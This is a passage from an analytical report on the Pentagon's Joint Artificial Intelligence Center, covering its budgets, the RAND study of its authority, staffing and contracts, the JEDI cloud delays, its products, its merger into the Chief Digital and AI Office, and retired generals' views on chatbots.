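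Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, a number that later grew to about a thousand. This time management did not give way. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists where employees had organized. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk", which the company challenged in court. Mulchandani's picture of an industry willing to work with the military is much more accurate now than in 2020, but many of the objections remain.

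### The comparison with China and Russia

Mulchandani told reporters that China "undeniably" led in some uses of AI, such as facial recognition for mass surveillance and text analysis for censorship. He said the United States chose not to build such systems, because of its constitution and privacy laws, and that the center was not investing in facial recognition. He believed the United States was "leading the world" in the military uses that mattered most.

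Mulchandani's evidence for the claim was "what we're doing here at JAIC". He did not compare American and Chinese systems, and the center's warfighting products were at best about to enter testing. The claim may have been true, but the press conference did not provide enough evidence to establish it.

He also said that China and Russia were not taking the ethical precautions that the Pentagon was. He could point to some American precautions, since the center had an ethics team and a testing team and was writing the department's new principles into contracts, although Freedberg noted that the principles were not yet legally binding. Freedberg reported no evidence about Chinese or Russian practice. His article also accidentally reverses the argument by saying that military AI in the United States is "governed far more strictly by rivals like China or Russia".

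In September the center brought together a dozen formal and informal allies, from Britain and Japan to Israel and Finland, to discuss ethics for military AI. China and Russia did not take part. According to Breaking Defense's *13 Nations Meet on Ethics for Military AI* (2020), an official said, "It's not about countering anybody," and added that the United States would welcome its competitors adopting responsible AI too.

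## Did the center get the money, staff and authority it needed, and what did it deliver?

The center got less money than the Pentagon had forecast, but enough to grow from four people to about 175 in under two years. It never got authority over the military services' AI projects. Some of its products reached users, though there is very little published evidence of how well they worked.

### The budget

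Press reports gave different figures for the center's budget, mainly because they covered different stages and parts of it. In July 2018 the Pentagon planned to spend $1.75 billion over six years, according to ClearanceJobs' *DoD Setting Up Joint Center to Advance Artificial Intelligence* (2018). That averages about $290 million a year, but by March 2019 the center had received less than $90 million, according to FedScoop's *White House looks to fund DOD's Joint AI Center*. This is consistent with the figure of about $89 million for fiscal 2019.

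The Pentagon first forecast a need for $414 million for fiscal 2020, then asked for much less. Freedberg and Inside Defense reported the request as $268 million, and FedScoop reported it as $208 million. Both numbers are right, but the smaller one covers only research money, listed as $208.8 million in the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). The remaining $59 million or so was presumably for running costs. FedScoop's figure therefore made the request look like half of the forecast when it was closer to two-thirds.

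Congress approved $242 million, according to figures Jack Shanahan gave Inside Defense, which the White House also used. Nearly all of the cut fell on research. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Department of Defense Fiscal Year (FY) 2021 Budget Estimates* (2020) attributes it to a "general reduction", which suggests that Congress was not objecting to any particular project.

| Fiscal year | Early forecast | Request | Approved by Congress |
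|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, total | $414 million | $268 million | $242 million |
| 2020, research only | | $208.8 million | $183.8 million |
| 2021, total | | $290 million | |
| 2021, research only | $34.1 million | $132.1 million | $137.1 million |

The forecast of $34.1 million for 2021 comes from the 2019 budget papers, which gave the same amount for every year through 2024. The figure looks like a placeholder, but it meant the center had no firm promise of money beyond its first large budget. A year later, the Pentagon planned to spend between $128 million and $155 million a year on the center's research through 2025.

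The research line then fell to $10 million in the 2022 request. The Pentagon had moved most of the money to a new software account, where it asked for another $186.6 million, according to the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Department of Defense Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Budget Estimates* (2021).

### The RAND study

Congress had ordered the department's senior AI official to produce a study of military AI. In December 2018, the month he became director, Shanahan asked the RAND Corporation to carry it out. RAND's report, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), drew on 102 interviews: 59 with Defense Department officials, nine with other federal officials, 25 with people in industry and nine with academics.

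The researchers found that the center had far less authority than its job required. It was supposed to coordinate AI across the department, but it could not redirect anyone's spending or stop a project that conflicted with the department's strategy. It could keep a list of projects, but they doubted this would do much to spread AI.

Many of the people Tarraf and colleagues interviewed were also unsure what the center was for. Some wanted a library of best practices. Others wanted a specialist office for tasks such as setting testing standards, or a more powerful agency reporting directly to the secretary or deputy secretary. The researchers thought the department had not decided either. Its AI strategy had no starting measurements or targets for judging progress, and they recommended that the center write a five-year plan with both.

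The services' strategies were meanwhile diverging, with the Army's concentrating on combat and the Air Force's on data and computing. One of the leaders of the Air Force's AI team was a captain, and the researchers took this fairly junior rank as a sign that the service was not making a major effort to centralize its work.

The study supported what Shanahan had been saying about data. Information was often missing, hard to trace or stuck in systems that could not exchange it. Different systems sometimes gave leaders different values for the same item, which made them less willing to trust any of the data.

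More worryingly, Tarraf and colleagues wrote that current testing methods were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Mathematical proofs of safety are hard to apply to large systems, and simulations can leave out something that matters in the real world. Some companies instead monitor their software in use and switch it off when it fails. That may not work in combat, where troops might notice the fault too late or be unable to do without the system.

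Commercial AI could also perform well by a standard that didn't suit military work. A search company mostly wants the results it shows to be relevant, while an analyst looking for missile launchers needs to find as many as possible, even if that means more false alarms.

The study predicted that office applications could spread across the department within five years. Tools that support military missions would take five to ten years, and most AI in weapons more than ten. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues' later summary, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gave Project Maven as an example of mission support. Maven's wide use by 2026 fits the forecast. But the timetable was awkward for the center because it was about to put most of its project money into warfighting.

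### Freedberg's caution about the study

In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized*, Freedberg explained the study's two options for strengthening the center. Congress could give the center legal authority over AI budgets and personnel in the services, which would reverse lawmakers' recent efforts to return power over weapons programs to the service chiefs. Or the department could act under existing law by strengthening each service's own AI office and forming a council of the offices' heads, which the center's director would chair but not control.

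He then gave readers "a word of caution." Congress had required a report without saying who should write it, and Shanahan had hired RAND. Freedberg respected RAND's scholarship but thought RAND was not known for challenging the basic premises of the questions the Pentagon asked.

The study supports his caution. Tarraf and colleagues stated that their analysis of the center's problems assumed it was the focal point for military AI and would remain so for several years. That assumption made them likely to recommend a stronger center and unlikely to recommend closing it. But they had some independent support for a central office, since people they interviewed in industry said centralizing had helped their own companies. Their criticism of the center's vague purpose and missing targets is also easier to trust because it embarrassed the client.

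In October 2019, too late for the study to consider, Deputy Defense Secretary David Norquist made a smaller change by naming the center's director the senior official for coordinating AI development. Freedberg found it "far from clear" what this meant in practice, and pointed out that the center could still offer the military services only guidance.

Freedberg was less careful with one number. He wrote that the public version of the study gave only one figure for AI-specific spending, $15 million, or 0.002 percent of the defense budget. He warned that this left out AI inside larger programs such as weapons, but that omission cannot explain such a low figure. Congress had just approved about 16 times as much for the center alone, and the Pentagon had requested $927 million for AI as a whole. The study's chapter on the center gives $15 million as the founding memo's threshold for coordinating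 projects, which Freedberg may have mistaken for total spending.

### Staff and contracts

The center began in summer 2018 with four people. When Shanahan arrived that December, most of its small staff were officers on loan from the services for six months, which gave them little time to learn the job before leaving. The center had 75 approved positions for fiscal 2020, according to Tarraf and colleagues. Shanahan put its staff at 175 in May 2020, but he included contractors, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The department expected to double the center's staff in the following fiscal year, according to Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022*.

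Hiring was difficult throughout the department. Officials told the RAND researchers that technology companies paid more and that the government took too long to hire. The department also had no clear way to track the AI specialists it already employed. The center did recruit experienced people, including Nand Mulchandani, for its most senior technical jobs.

The center also lacked the legal power to award and manage its own contracts, known as acquisition authority, and the staff to use that power. It had to buy through agencies such as the General Services Administration, which handled the Booz Allen Hamilton contract, and the Defense Information Systems Agency. On May 21, 2020, shortly before he retired, Shanahan told a webinar that these agencies had supported him well but that the arrangement was "not going to be fast enough" as spending grew, according to C4ISRNET.

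Congress gave the center its own acquisition authority in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law in January 2021. The act limited new contracts under this authority to $75 million a year, about a quarter of what the Pentagon had requested for the center that year. It also had the center report to the deputy defense secretary instead of the chief information officer, who is less senior. Neither change gave the center control over the services' budgets.

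### JEDI and Project Salus

The center had planned to run its software on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud system for the whole department. Machine learning needs a lot of data and computing power, and a shared cloud can supply both more cheaply than many separate networks. Shanahan also wanted to use the cloud to update algorithms around the world in minutes, instead of spending months "running around gold disks".

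Microsoft won the JEDI contract in 2019, but Amazon challenged the award and a court halted the work. "It slowed us down, no question about it," Shanahan said in Freedberg's Breaking Defense article *Joint AI Center Turns To Air Force cloudONE As JEDI Stalls*.

Without JEDI, the center ran Project Salus, its pandemic supply forecast, on an Air Force cloud at Hanscom Air Force Base that Shanahan had already used for Project Maven. The software combined data from 70 sources. Shanahan said it went from a sketch on a "bar napkin" to a minimum viable product in 29 days. Mulchandani's figure of seven or eight days probably refers to an earlier demonstration.

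Salus is good evidence that the center could build something quickly in an emergency. It also shows how much that speed depended on borrowed equipment and on Shanahan knowing where to find it. Freedberg did not report whether the predictions were accurate or whether the National Guard moved any supplies because of them, so the 29 days show only how fast the center worked.

The Hanscom arrangement was due to end in the fall of 2020, and the center planned to move to cloudONE, another Air Force system. Freedberg explained that cloudONE was part of a set of Air Force projects for military command and control, whereas JEDI was meant for general use. The center was supposed to provide shared technology to the services, but in the meantime it relied on the Air Force for its own technology. The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021.

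### The Joint Common Foundation

JEDI's troubles also delayed the Joint Common Foundation, the center's cloud-based collection of data, tools and workspaces for building AI. Different parts of the department had been solving the same problems separately, often in incompatible ways, and smaller organizations could not afford to start. The foundation would let any of them reuse existing work. Shanahan said he wanted someone on a battlefield in Afghanistan to be able to build an app with it "in real time".

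In August 2019 the center was still putting together what Shanahan called "Version 0.5" of its AI toolkit. A year later it hired Deloitte Consulting to assemble the system, manage the subcontractors and keep everything secure and up to date. The $106 million in the headline of Breaking Defense's *Deloitte Wins $106M JAIC Contract To Build AI Toolkit* is the most the contract could be worth over four years. The Pentagon initially committed $31 million for one year and could then decide each year whether to continue.

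The center expected to do 90 percent of its own development and testing on the foundation by fiscal 2021 and to have it fully working by fiscal 2022, according to the Defense Information Systems Agency. The services were still not required to use it. In February 2022 GAO judged it "too soon to assess effectiveness" of the department's efforts, including a shared platform and new training, to overcome its AI problems.

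### What reached users

The clearest examples of what the center delivered are the helicopter engine algorithm and Project Salus. The evidence for both comes from statements by the officials in charge, without a published comparison showing, for example, how many engine failures the mechanics avoided.

By May 2021 the center had many other products, but the Defense Information Systems Agency's budget papers describe most as still in development or about to move to another organization. The center planned to begin introducing software for analyzing medical images at military hospitals in fiscal 2022. It also planned to field-test a ground surveillance system and to work on processing more sensor data aboard Reaper drones. A health project had a measurable target, to cut the time for decisions about troops' readiness and disabilities from hours to minutes, but the papers do not report whether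 the project met it.

The center had set itself few targets of this kind. Its 2019 budget papers list five measures of performance (time, money, realism, fidelity and transition) but give no numbers for any of them. "Time", for instance, means helping troops do things faster than they can now, a standard by which almost any project could be called a success.

Independent reviewers mainly found problems with management. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) examined the department's progress on rules for AI and its protection of AI data from cyberattack. The center had missed a March 2020 deadline for issuing a governance framework, according to C4ISRNET's *Watchdog finds the Pentagon needs to improve artificial intelligence project management* (2020), and the public version of the audit blacked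 out the new date. The auditors also wanted a standard definition of AI and an accurate way to track projects.

The center gave Congress an inventory of AI projects in April 2021, but it left out classified projects and those funded from operating budgets. Officials could not estimate how many were missing, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022). Of about 125 projects outside the services, only eight had money from procurement budgets, which normally pay for finished equipment. This suggests few had got past development, though a software project can reach users without procurement money.

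GAO reached a similar conclusion about the whole department in 2022, finding that most of its AI for warfighting was still in development. Research officials told the auditors that the department had no deep learning in use. That is hard to reconcile with Project Maven, since deep learning is the standard method for recognizing objects in images. Either the officials defined deep learning unusually narrowly or they did not know what another part of the Pentagon was doing, which was the kind of confusion the center was supposed to reduce.

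### Groen and the end of the center

Under Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, the center put more effort into helping other organizations build and use AI themselves. According to Breaking Defense, Groen told commanders that AI was not "a black box that a contractor is going to deliver to you" and that they had to decide which data they needed to make their own decisions. This suited a center that could not order anyone to adopt its products. It also made the center's success harder to measure, because it would share the credit with whoever did the work.

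The center did not last long enough to show whether the new approach would succeed. In December 2021 the deputy defense secretary announced a new Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose office would replace the center. The job began on February 1, 2022, and the center stopped being a separate organization on June 1. The new office also absorbed the department's chief data officer and the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists.

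The RAND researchers had expected a successful central office to close once AI had spread through the department, but they thought this would take ten years or more. The center closed after four years, with that work unfinished. In March 2022, GAO found that the department still had no guidance clearly defining who was responsible for what in AI.

The merger did not quickly solve this. In November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* found that the new office was late in producing both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy.

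In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, Shanahan (2023) called the merger "laudable" but told senators that the department was still struggling to get beyond individual AI projects. He thought funding did not match its leaders' rhetoric. He also said Maven and the center had shown the limits of attaching AI to old systems as a "sidecar". He urged the services to include AI in new equipment from the start, which would leave even more of the work to them.

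### The generals and the chatbots

Freedberg interviewed Shanahan and Groen, both retired by then, again in 2023 for Breaking Defense's *Pentagon should experiment with AIs like ChatGPT*. They saw great promise in chatbots that could search intelligence files and summarize them in plain English, but Shanahan called the chatbots' tendency to output false information "a showstopper for intelligence".

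For this interview, Freedberg also had ChatGPT write biographies of the two men, who then checked them. It falsely described Shanahan as a fighter pilot, an Air Force Academy graduate and an adviser to the AI company DeepMind. A newer version listed two children who did not exist. Freedberg explained that the software predicted likely words from patterns in its training and did not look up facts, so it could attribute a typical Air Force officer's career to a general.

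Shanahan still wanted to give the tools to users soon, with limits and training, and improve them based on feedback, much as he had with Maven. He thought office work such as budgeting and logistics was the best place to start. Groen was more cautious and wanted the Pentagon to concentrate first on specialized AI it already understood. Three years later, the Pentagon's agreements with Google and its rivals covered such tools even on classified networks.
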